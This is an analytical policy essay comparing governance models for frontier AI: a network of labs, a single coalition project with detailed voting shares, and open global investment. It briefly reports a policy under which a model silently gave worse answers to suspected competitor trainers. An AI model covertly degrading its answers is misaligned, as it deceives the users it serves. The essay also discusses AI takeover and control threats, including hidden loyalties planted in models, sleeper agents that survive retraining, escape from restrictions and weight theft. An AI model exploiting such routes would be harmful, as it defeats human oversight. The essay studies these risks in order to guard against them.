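In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* called for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, and proof to independent experts that a system is safe before developers train or deploy it. Most of these measures regulate whoever is building AI but don't create anyone able to counter them. Bengio again named concentration of power as a global threat, but he didn't mention a network of labs. In 2023 he had warned that licensing could leave the most dangerous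 AI to a few labs and give the people who control them too much power. He proposed the network, with its limited mission and shared governance, partly to address that danger, so licensing without it leaves the danger in place.

Bengio has continued to raise this problem. He said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'* (2026) that using AI to preserve monopolies, or to strengthen politicians against their opponents, gets too little attention. In September he also spoke of "values of power sharing", according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

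Meanwhile, Yoshua Bengio has founded one lab himself, LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. It is developing "Scientist AI", a system that is meant to give reliable, evidence-based answers without having goals of its own and could act as a guardrail on other AI systems. If Scientist AI works, it would make the AI less likely to escape. It would do less to stop a rogue operator, since an AI without goals still answers its operators' questions.

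LawZero is also small. Canada and Germany have committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to it, less than a hundredth of what Juijn and colleagues thought a serious CERN for AI would need over three years. In an October open letter, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), Bengio mentioned a plan to secure billions more.

A network outside the United States and China would need money on that scale. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) estimates that such countries could probably pool enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years, but would have to invest much more to keep up afterwards. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than those two. Some of the 87 may well work for American companies, so they are best seen as people the network could try to recruit.

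### Secrecy towards the public, openness between labs

Bengio wants secrecy because a published defence helps an attacker design around it. But the public then can't tell whether the labs are keeping to their mission, and independent researchers can't point out the labs' mistakes. If the work is classified, governments also decide who gets a security clearance, which lets them quietly choose the staff of labs they have promised not to control.

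The network handles this better than a single secret project would, because experts in the other four labs know the latest techniques and have reason to look for signs of trouble. This works as long as the labs remain suspicious of one another. But people who share secrets for years, attend the same closed meetings and depend on the same funders may become reluctant to report their colleagues.

The labs could also keep less secret. In the 2024 paper, Bengio distinguishes research that makes the world safer if everyone has it, such as general methods for evaluating risks, from research that increases the danger by making AI more capable. He admits that the two overlap, because predicting harm better requires more capable AI. Labs can more easily report incidents without revealing their methods. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international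 AI regulator* that Hinton and Bengio backed an open letter that pushes for AI breaches to be made public. The labs could likewise announce, without publishing the defences involved, that a model had escaped its restrictions or an employee had misused it.

### More places to steal from

Five labs with comparable models give a thief five targets, and the thief can choose the one with the worst security. If each lab had a 2% chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would again be about 9.6%. Here the other labs' good behaviour doesn't undo the theft, because the thief keeps the copy and may also learn how the defences work.

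Labs can limit the damage from a theft by sharing their findings but not their weights, so that a single theft exposes one model rather than five. The umbrella body could also hold every lab to the same security standard and suspend sharing with any lab that fell short. If a hostile state steals a model and already has the chips to run it, the network has to rely on its own AI being at least as good as the copy. One advantage of having five sites is that a host state that seizes the lab on its territory gets only one of them.

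### The umbrella body as a new centre of power

That advantage disappears if the umbrella body pools the computing in one country. Whoever controlled the shared data centre could cut off all five labs at once. A director of the umbrella body who also controlled the labs' money and safety rules would be in much the same position as the director of a single project. Bengio sees the general danger, and his reason for wanting independent labs is to avoid putting them all under "a single strong-handed authority".

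He doesn't say how strong the umbrella body should be. If it is too weak, a lab can stop sharing its discoveries and pull ahead, and nobody can make it share them. One solution would be to let the body inspect the labs and announce when one is withholding results, but leave the weights, the staff and most of the chips with the labs. The other labs and their governments would then decide what to do.

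The 2024 comparison with CERN suggests another safeguard. CERN must follow the regulations of its host countries, and those countries have obligations to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which a separate treaty created. Likewise, one body could run the shared facilities while another, with different staff and funding, set the safety rules, so that a plotter would have to gain control of both.

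### Governments that pay but promise not to direct

A government that pays for a lab can influence it without giving an order. It can delay a grant, ask for a project that suits its army, or hint to the director that it may cut next year's budget. Bengio proposes negotiating the funding among several democracies, so that the labs can jointly rule out work aimed at dominance.

LawZero is an early, small test of whether governments can fund a lab without directing it. Its non-profit structure is meant to insulate it from "market and government pressures", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In the press release announcing the money, LawZero (2026) quoted a Canadian minister who wanted AI built "on Canadian terms" and a German one who spoke of strengthening "our technological sovereignty". Seven months earlier, the two governments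 had committed to "sovereign AI capabilities" in the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). These statements suggest that governments fund such labs partly in the hope of a national advantage, and may expect one if the research succeeds, though the statements are not evidence that either government has interfered with LawZero's research.

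Better contracts would help. A lab with five equal funders, each paying several years in advance, could lose any one of them and keep 80% of its income, and a treaty could forbid a government to fund only the lab on its own soil. In an emergency, though, a government could break the contract and send in the police. The network is supposed to survive that if most of the other governments keep their promises and their labs can contain the one that was seized.

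## The case for one project run by a coalition of governments

Every lab in Bengio's network is another place where someone might steal or misuse the AI. Supporters of a single project would rather have many governments guard one AI together.

### Time to slow down

Competing developers have reason to keep going even when all of them would prefer to stop. Suppose a lab finds signs that its newest model is deceiving its testers. Understanding the problem would take four months, but the closest competitor is only six weeks behind. If the lab stops, that competitor takes the lead, perhaps with a model that has the same fault. A project that is a year ahead of everyone else could stop for four months and still be ahead.

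Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives this breathing space as the first reason for wanting a monopoly on AGI, even a short one. A pause of a few months during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable because AI systems could by then do much more safety research than human researchers can today. Forethought thinks people could control such AI researchers, or simply pay them, even if they were imperfectly aligned, as long as they were only about as capable as humans.

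A project without rivals could also choose what to develop first. It could hold back military uses and ban the most dangerous applications without worrying that a competitor would sell them instead.

To get far enough ahead, the project would train models perhaps three or ten times larger than companies otherwise would, which would bring AGI sooner. The plan's author would gladly accept that in return for more control over when development stops and starts. This is a good trade only if the project uses its lead to slow down and no serious competitor stays outside. If China declines to join and is close behind, the race continues between two blocs.

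Better security is another advantage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes what it takes to keep out a determined state. Staff work in windowless rooms without their phones, investigators look into their finances and private lives, and some need permission to attend a conference abroad. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had protections likely to stop criminal gangs or its own insiders, let alone foreign intelligence services. A company that adopted such rules on its own would lose staff to competitors and slow its research, so he expects companies to adopt them only where governments require it.

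### Governments that fear one another

Political leaders would have to give a single project checks strong enough to make up for its lack of rivals. Forethought gives two reasons to expect a coalition of democracies to do so. Each government fears that the others will dominate it, so each will insist on checks before it joins. And few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want dictatorship than a single leader picked at random.

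Some invented numbers show how much the second reason could matter. Suppose each of nine leaders has a 10% chance of wanting to rule as a dictator, independently of the others. If one of them controls the project, the chance that a would-be dictator controls it is 10%. The chance that at least five of the nine, a majority, want to be dictators is about 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100. Shared causes would raise that figure, as they did for the five labs, because democracies sometimes turn authoritarian in waves. The calculation also assumes equal votes. If one country has most of the votes, the chance is 10% for any decision that country can make alone.

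Belfield adds that a coalition finds it harder to act in secret. The American government hid the money for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president. A joint AI project of similar size would face public debate in several countries, and its members would have to tell one another about large training runs. An adversary would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because a leader planning one would first have to persuade the allies and companies to take part without anyone else finding out.

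### A world monopoly and an allied partnership

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go further than most supporters of a joint project. They propose one highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, as the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a compute limit, with 10²⁴ operations as the suggested figure. That is about a twentieth of what GPT-4 had used by Belfield's figures, so the ban would have covered models that already existed.

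The consortium would first try to build models that match existing ones and that it could prove safe. It would make its models more capable only if this succeeded. If it failed, it would stop and wait for new ideas. Its first products would be narrow scientific systems, whose discoveries it could share with every member at little cost. *Taking control* (2023) recommends the same consortium as a way to give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI.

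Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside and propose no voting rules, so they don't settle who would direct the world's only advanced AI. They acknowledge that including more countries may weaken security, and suggest that many countries join the ban but few take part in the most sensitive research. Scientists would work in separate compartments under strict monitoring. The compartments would limit what a spy could steal, but would also make it harder for honest employees to notice misuse.

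Belfield proposes a partnership, closer to existing alliances, between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and receive technology according to what they contribute. The partnership would start with a pilot and then decide every year or two whether to pay for the next, larger computing cluster. It would buy up the best new chips to absorb rival projects without needing to ban them.

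Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a national one on seven criteria. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, and he says the field has no consensus.

He expects the American government to consult its allies but make the decisions itself, because it would not risk being outvoted. The allies could complain or leave. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project on similarly weak terms, and after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb. An ally that remembers this would want votes, and Forethought proposes giving allies some.

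### The Intelsat for AGI plan

Like Forethought's note on world government, this plan is unfinished work that its author has set aside. The author expects many details to be wrong but wants them specific enough for others to criticise.

The plan has nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, including the United States. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. China and Taiwan could both become ordinary members, with Taiwan investing as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization. The EU and companies worth more than $1 trillion could buy shares as well.

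Members would agree not to train models above 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. They would also let the project check that their own models could not do much to automate AI research. Non-members that respect the limit would be "in good standing" and would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that break the limit would lose all trade in AI.

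The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AI. Forethought's proposed physical safeguards are to split the encrypted weights between the founders, spread the data centres over several countries and give every founder access to a kill switch. The founding treaty would be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

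### Who can pass a decision, and who can block it

Countries vote according to the shares they hold. The United States holds 52%, and the eight other founders together hold 15%. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, half of it in equal portions and half by population. The remaining 23% is for sale in stages to countries, companies and individuals, but companies and individuals get no votes.

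Most decisions need a simple majority. The United States can make these alone because the other countries together have at most 48% of the vote.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. They include:

- which company develops the AI,
- what limits the model specification must respect,
- when to deploy a model or release its weights,
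- whom to exclude from membership, and which non-members are in good standing,
- how to enforce the agreements, and whether to amend the treaty.

If every share carries a vote, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds. The eight other founders have 15, so the nine can pass anything they all agree on, by a margin of a third of a percentage point. Even if China bought the whole 23% and won over every country in good standing, it could not block the founders if they voted together. But if one of the other eight founders, holding an average share, dissents, the remaining founders have only 65.1% and need outside votes.

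But if companies buy all 23%, only 77 of the 100 shares carry votes. The United States has 52 of those 77, or 67.5%, and meets the two-thirds test alone. The same is true before the project has sold any of the 23%, if unsold shares carry no votes.

It is also unclear whether the countries in good standing can vote. Forethought's proposal gives them shares even if they have invested nothing, but it reserves board seats for countries that have provided more than 1% of the investment. The American position depends heavily on whether the countries in good standing can vote.

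| Who holds the 23% | Do countries in good standing vote? | American share of the votes | Further shares the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52% | 14.7 |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | 8 |
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 67.5% | None |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 77.6% | None |

If countries in good standing vote, the United States can meet the two-thirds test alone once companies have bought 22 of the 23 percentage points. If those countries don't vote, 12 points are enough.

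The founders' condition is then the only check on the United States. It is a fairly strong check, because the United States needs the support of five other founders. Any four founders can block it, even though four of average size hold only 7.5% of the shares. The Five Eyes are one country short of the required six, so the four chip-making countries can block them by acting together.

The draft treaty in the plan's appendix requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions but doesn't mention the founders' separate agreement. The body of the plan states this condition twice, so the omission may be an oversight, but governments would have to follow the treaty text.

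| Decision | Who can pass it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The US alone | The US alone |
| Major, with the founders' condition | The US and five other founders, with more votes if they fall short of two thirds | The US, any four other founders, or members with over a third of the votes |
| Major, under the draft treaty, if every share votes | The US with 14.7 more points | The US, or members with over a third of the votes |
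| Major, under the draft treaty, if companies hold the 23% | The US alone | The US alone |

In the last case, the United States could rewrite the treaty alone. It could also remove the limits on the model specification, including Forethought's example of a rule against making the AI loyal to any single country or person. Because excluding a willing investor is a major decision, the United States could also turn away countries that wanted to buy shares and leave those shares to companies that can't vote.

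Even with the founders' condition, the other members have no say in many of the decisions that matter for a takeover. The draft's list of major decisions does not include appointing the director or the head of security, deciding who may use the strongest model, or pausing a training run. If these are ordinary decisions, the United States makes them alone, and the eight other founders together could not vote to stop a run that frightened them. They could refuse to let the project deploy the finished model, but it is unclear from the draft whether using a model inside the project counts as deployment. A plot like the one between the director and the security chief would need little more than internal use until its last stages.

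The draft requires a policy, approved by two thirds of the votes, for scaling up the project's models safely. The other founders could insist that this policy specify which warning signs would require the project to stop, so that a pause would not depend on an American vote when those signs appeared. They would have to secure this before joining, while they still had bargaining power.

### Why the United States might agree

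The plan gives the United States a majority because Forethought thinks Washington would refuse anything less. It also gives the United States a monopoly that it largely controls. Allies would share costs that, on current trends, could reach $1 trillion for a single training run by the end of the decade. They could also give American buyers priority for chips and refuse to supply countries that broke the rules. Researchers who would hesitate to build AGI for one government might join a project with more checks.

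Allies could also threaten the United States if it went ahead alone. Besides withholding chip-making equipment or threatening war, they could close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or found a rival project, as European countries did when they founded Airbus to compete with Boeing.

The plan's author accepts that most of these threats sound far-fetched today. They would be more believable if governments thought that an intelligence explosion was close and that whoever missed it might lose all power. The author thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders believe this, but that they will probably see AI as an invention on the scale of electricity or the internet. In that case, persuasion would depend more on the offer to share costs.

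### How Intelsat's votes changed

Intelsat is the main evidence that a dominant country might accept such terms. The United States could have built a satellite network alone in the early 1960s. It had the best technology, and investors wanted more shares than were available in COMSAT, the private company set up under a 1962 law to work with other countries on the network. According to Forethought, the United States chose partnership without much pressure from its allies. It needed other countries to accept ground stations on their soil, and it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which imposing an American system on everyone else would have spoiled.

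The first agreements, signed in 1964, based votes on expected use of the network, measured by long-distance telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. Its share would fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%, because the agreements limited the newcomers' combined share.

Fourteen kinds of important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so at least some European members had to agree. For some of these, such as budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay a contract for two months but couldn't stop it if those three countries sided with Washington. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

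This rule was safer for the smaller partners than the two-thirds test in Intelsat for AGI because it required a fixed number of votes on top of the American ones. The United States always needed other partners' votes, however large its share became. A similar rule in the AGI treaty would prevent companies' purchases from giving the United States control of major decisions.

The 1964 agreements were temporary, as the AGI treaty would be. Talks on permanent agreements began in 1969, and those agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the network, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which the first agreements had not allowed.

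The partners had gained a lot even under the unequal terms. They received satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to the inventions and technical data, and the right to run their own ground stations. Their companies could win contracts in proportion to their country's investment if their price and quality were competitive. European governments had thought about threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc and got a better deal than they could have won separately.

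Intelsat's network reached every inhabited region in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### Where satellites differ from AGI

According to Forethought, AGI differs from satellites in several ways. It could be worth far more, which makes even a small share attractive and an agreement easier to reach. It also has much greater military value, so an AGI project would run into export laws much more often than Intelsat, which struggled to obtain technical information from military satellites because American law restricted its export. Governments have so far been less involved in developing AGI than they were in developing satellites, so they would have to hire expertise quickly.

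The United States needed little foreign technology in 1964, but it now needs chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands. That dependence should get its allies better terms, though it could also slow the talks. The 1964 agreement came quickly partly because the Europeans had no real alternative.

The timing of the permanent agreement matters more to the danger of a takeover than any of these. All sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could accept poor terms in 1964, knowing they would be in a stronger position later, and the United States could give up votes in 1973 without giving up much power. An intelligence explosion could reverse this. If the United States emerged from it controlling superintelligence, its partners would have little left to bargain with, and under the AGI treaty, talks on permanent terms might not begin until years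 afterwards.

Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance to grow. The obvious response for its allies is to settle the permanent terms before AGI exists, while chip production still depends on those allies. However, this would lose some of the speed that makes a temporary agreement attractive.

### Could the partners stop the United States?

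On paper, any four founders can block a major American decision, but some would find it hard to refuse the United States. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for their defence, and Belfield doubts that Britain or France would replace that protection if the United States withdrew it. The other Five Eyes countries depend on shared intelligence. A president who wanted to change the model specification could approach the founders one at a time and would need only five to agree.

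Forming a bloc first, as the Europeans did with Intelsat, would make this harder. Forethought recommends that a small group of other democracies agree on their position before they approach Washington. The chip-making countries have the most leverage because they can withhold something the project needs, but that leverage may not last. Forethought itself says the United States could stop depending on them once it owns enough chips to develop AGI, which is about when the allies would most need their leverage.

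The United States might also ignore the vote. If American forces occupied the data centres, the other founders' objections would make little difference. The split weights and kill switches are meant for this situation, but Forethought suspects that the United States would refuse shared kill switches. Without physical safeguards, the partners could only protest, withdraw or retaliate from outside.

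The treaty would still offer some protection. A president who seized a joint project would openly break an agreement with eight allies, whereas misusing a purely national one might break no rule that foreigners could point to. The breach would warn other governments that something is wrong and give officials, judges and members of Congress at home a clear reason to resist. This helps most against a president who still needs their cooperation, and AI that replaces soldiers and civil servants would reduce that need.

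If the partners do have real power to block decisions, they may block too many. Belfield fears gridlock under equal or unanimous voting, which is partly why he expects the United States to decide. A deadlock over deploying a new model leaves the model unused, which is usually the safer result, but a deadlock over correcting a faulty specification or punishing a country that is secretly training a large model lets the danger continue until members agree. Repeated deadlock would also give the United States an excuse to act alone.

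A compromise based on Intelsat's 60-day rule would let decisions to fix or stop something pass with fewer votes after a short delay, but keep the higher requirement for decisions to deploy or release a model. An American government could then abuse the lower requirement to slow the project down, but not to gain new powers.

Including more governments also means that more people know the project's secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the American army kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret although about 130,000 people worked on it. The army kept it from the public, but the Soviet Union had spies in the project. Belfield calls the physicist Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who had fled Nazi Germany, perhaps the most important of them. Several of the others were American, so excluding allies would not have kept the secret from the Soviet Union.

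Belfield would keep the computing clusters in the United States under American guard and require strict vetting, as the allies already do when they share military intelligence. This protects the AI from foreign spies but gives the country most able to seize the project even more control over it. A coalition can avoid some of this conflict between security and shared control, because member governments can vote on whether to deploy a model and send inspectors to watch the tests without holding a usable copy of the weights. But inspectors need much deeper access to find a hidden loyalty in a model, and each additional inspector is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

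A coalition has a clearer advantage over a project run by the United States alone than over competing companies, because the national project would concentrate power just as much, with fewer checks on it. The choice between a coalition and well-regulated companies is closer. Forethought tentatively prefers the coalition but worries about slow and poor decisions and about putting so much power in one organisation.

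Its author has become more hesitant since first writing the plan, because he now thinks it more likely that the intelligence explosion will be milder and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Both would weaken the case for a monopoly. If progress stays gradual, perhaps no developer will gain a decisive lead, and companies can watch and correct one another. A single project would then have removed those competitors to prevent a smaller danger than its founders had feared.

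## The case against a single project

Not creating a monopoly may be the surest protection against someone capturing it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging the West's leading AI developers would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power. Forethought had in mind a project close to the American government. A project run by a coalition would depend less on one president, but it would also remove the competing labs.

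### Racing at home and racing with China

A merger would end the race between Western labs, but Forethought thinks this would help less than it first appears to, because teams inside one project can also race each other and governments can regulate separate labs. Competition also leads labs to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals, and make safer products if customers want them and can recognise them. But customers can spot an unreliable assistant far more easily than one with a hidden loyalty, so pressure from customers does little to prevent a plot by insiders.

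The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips should speed up the merged project, and a bigger lead would give it more time to pause later. But China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently, or blockade Taiwan to slow the project. The merged project might also lose time to bureaucracy and try fewer ideas. Even with a bigger lead, a government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause. This is a problem for supporters of a coalition, whose first reason for wanting a monopoly is the freedom to pause.

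### Losing the outsiders who could check it

Rival labs have the expertise to expose misuse and a commercial motive to do it. Merging them into a single project would remove this check and, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* also warns, leave every customer dependent on one supplier. A ministry that buys from four labs can switch if one cuts it off, but with a single supplier it would have no alternative if it were cut off or did not trust the model.

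Competing labs also have to sell their best models quickly and cheaply, because a rival will if they don't. A monopoly can keep its best models to itself. Forethought thinks this would greatly weaken everyone else, since future AI will let people do far more than they can with today's chatbots.

The merged project would also grow closer to the government, because a president doesn't have time to work closely with five labs but could with one. The labs and the government would then no longer be separate centres of power. If a coalition ran the project, the same could happen between the project and its host state.

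Rules could replace some of what competition does. Governments could let many companies sell the project's models, and forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought considers such rules weaker than competition because they work only if someone is still strong enough to punish the project for breaking them, while a lab that falls behind its competitors loses customers without any enforcement. Forethought had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem.

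### Security

A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. But it would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack harder and earlier, before the defences were ready. Some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could be easier to break into than several small ones.

Forethought argues that most criminals and smaller states would probably find the merged project too hard to steal from, but that China has the resources to keep trying and would have a stronger motive than before. A merger is therefore more likely to limit how many groups obtain the model weights than to keep them from China. Governments could also impose high security standards on several separate labs, which might accept the cost because the profits from AGI would be so large.

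### How confident Forethought is

Forethought calls its conclusion a best guess and says that nobody should be very confident that a merger would be good. It says the conclusion could be wrong if only a single project can be made secure, if regulators fail to slow the race between companies, if China lacks the chips to speed up in response to a merger, or if someone designs a central project that reliably shares its AI and resists a coup.

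The case against a single project depends heavily on how dangerous misaligned AI is. Forethought puts the chance that it causes a catastrophe at below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thought the chance was 50% could accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for more time to work on alignment. Forethought also thinks that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement, a single project or several, matters more than the number of projects. The good versions of both need a competent government, so a country that would regulate several labs badly would probably also run a single project badly.

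Some supporters of a merger say AGI development will end up in one project anyway, because training will cost too much for more than one, the first lab to automate AI research will leave the rest behind, or the government will step in. On costs, Forethought replies that two projects can both make a profit if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train.

To stop one lab from pulling far ahead, Forethought suggests outside oversight, cheap access to the leader's models, and a duty to sell older weights to competitors. Those weights would be from models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the leader's best model. This would keep competitors within a factor of ten of the leader, though that gap might still be too large, depending on what a tenfold advantage can do. The gap could also exceed tenfold if the leader hid its best model.

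### How close the leading developers are

No developer has such a runaway lead yet. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and the median model has led for about seven weeks. These figures count models, so some of the changes may be between models from the same company.

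Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the leading closed models by four months on average, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Both sides can use these numbers. Several labs are close enough to audit each other with comparable AI, which opponents of a merger want to preserve. But a lab that stopped for four months to fix a dangerous model would usually lose its lead, while a merged Western project could pause that long and, going by the average, still be ahead of China. The index may not cover models that companies have not released, and small gaps could widen quickly once AI does the research.

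Even a close race between a handful of companies leaves most people out of work on the most advanced AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Konwinski (2026) objects that these companies already decide who may do that work. He cites an Anthropic policy under which a model could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained.

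Konwinski wants a well-funded research commons, where scientists could use the best models and large amounts of compute without joining a company. He admits that it could not match the biggest labs' budgets, but it could still train the people an auditor needs, who understand the latest techniques and don't work for any of the labs.

### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a model that builds on existing companies. Investors anywhere in the world could buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. The host government would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom says the present situation is already a rough version of this. He offers the model for comparison with other plans and doesn't claim great confidence in it.

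Bostrom's model works with several companies or with one, and he doesn't choose between them. In the one-company version, governments subsidize a firm he calls AGI Corp and hold back its competitors, and AGI Corp buys some of them. Foreign governments, including America's rivals, may buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. AGI Corp would also be a monopoly, so only the version with several companies answers Forethought's objection.

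Bostrom hopes that wide ownership would protect the companies in two ways. Powerful people in many countries would oppose a government seizure of the companies because they would lose money. A rival country could also buy a share of the profits and some votes, which would give it less reason to race or to sabotage the leader. He concedes that wide ownership would not be enough today to make America's rivals give up their own projects.

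Someone can control the company while owning few of its shares. Bostrom illustrates the model with three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 1% of the shares were in the top class and the rest in the bottom one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would ideally spread votes widely, but he also suggests giving the top class to founders and other key parties. A 20% limit on a country's shares would not stop it from dominating the company unless the limit also applied to votes.

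Bostrom argues that even unequal share ownership is fairer than a national project. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, he puts world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, it would score 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2% of the world's people. The nine founders of Intelsat for AGI have about 9% of the world's people, so equal stakes for all their citizens would score about 0.91, which is better than the national project and no worse than the stock market.

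Bostrom also thinks investors could trust American property law more than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, and the other countries then have no remedy in American courts. The Fifth Amendment, however, requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue. But this protects the value of their investment better than their control of the company. In 1876–77 the United States seized land that a treaty had guaranteed to the Sioux. The Supreme Court awarded them money in 1980, but they have refused it because they want the land back. Shareholders could likewise receive a fair price for AGI Corp while the government kept the weights.

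Under this model, a chief executive could still build a hidden loyalty into the company's AI, and holders of high-vote shares could protect him from dismissal. The host government could also demand exclusive access. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow during rapid progress, so he suggests placing government representatives inside the company or even forming a public-private partnership. These measures would help the government catch a rogue executive, but they would also bring the company and government closer together, which is one of the dangers Forethought sees in a merger.

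One reader of the online forum LessWrong also objected that the plan would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors, who in his view had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that governments could tax very large gains more heavily, but should be reluctant to confiscate what people had earned under the existing rules.

### One body to train the model, many firms to sell it

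Forethought also suggests splitting the work between a central body and several private companies. The central body would do the pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and would test the result for safety. It would then have to give the companies access to models close to its best, which they would adapt and sell to the public. A fuller version has more than five such companies and bars the central body from doing anything else, so it could not sell AI services, charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying.

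This would end the Western race to train ever larger models while still letting customers choose between suppliers. Each company could abuse its own customers, for example by adapting its model to favour the company's owner, but the other companies would have the skill and motive to expose the abuse.

The central body is the greater danger. Its staff could put a secret loyalty into the base model that every company would build on, and the sleeper-agent experiments suggest that the companies' further training might not remove it. The body would also need AI researchers of its own, so its operators would have the strongest research AI regardless of the rules on sales. They could also give a favoured company better access than the rest. Companies could check for some of these abuses if they received the weights and the records of the training data, but they would have to protect the weights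 from theft.

Forethought mentions an alternative in which several labs train their own models but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable one. Corrupt officials at that body could hold back one lab to help another. But they would have no advanced AI to misuse, which makes them much less dangerous than the staff of a central project that trains the models itself.

### Why good intentions may not be enough

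In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) compares a single AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* that gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts even people who want to use it well. He deliberately argues only one side, but accepts that such a project may be inevitable or the best option available.

His first objection holds even if the project never harms anyone. If it could take over the world, everyone else would live at its mercy, and he thinks that is bad in itself, just as being a slave is bad even under a kind master. He takes the comparison from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who understands freedom as not being under anyone's arbitrary power. People can refuse a company's product or a campaigner's argument, but they could not refuse a project with a decisive strategic advantage.

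Cotton-Barratt thinks a large coalition would be better but would still need its citizens' consent, and ideally their oversight. There may be no time to get that consent early in a fast intelligence explosion. People outside the coalition would have no vote. The objection shows that a monopoly wrongs people, but a government might still choose one if it expected a worse ruler to win otherwise.

Cotton-Barratt's second objection is that power changes those who hold it. People behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. Someone with enough power no longer feels this pressure, and subordinates stop bringing them bad news. People willing to do unethical things for power are also more likely to gain it. He believes the same is true of organisations, so a board that began with good intentions could lose them after the treaty was signed.

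Several projects would preserve some of that pressure, because they could punish any one of them that behaved badly and would have to compete for customers. Cotton-Barratt worries that a small number might collude. Ordinary cartels often break down because each member can gain by undercutting the others. Labs that could dominate the world together would have less reason to undercut each other, since a share in permanent power might be worth more than any sales. Each would still have to trust its partners not to turn on it, but having fewer partners would make the plan easier to keep secret.

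Shared owners could weaken competition too. Bostrom notes that investors can protect themselves by buying shares in every leading company. He adds that three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, already control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. An investor who owns part of every lab loses little if the labs stop competing. Weaker competition is still far from a joint coup, but governments that rely on several labs to check one another should find out who owns them. Bengio's publicly funded labs would not have this problem, though they could share funders.

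### The reply from supporters of a joint project

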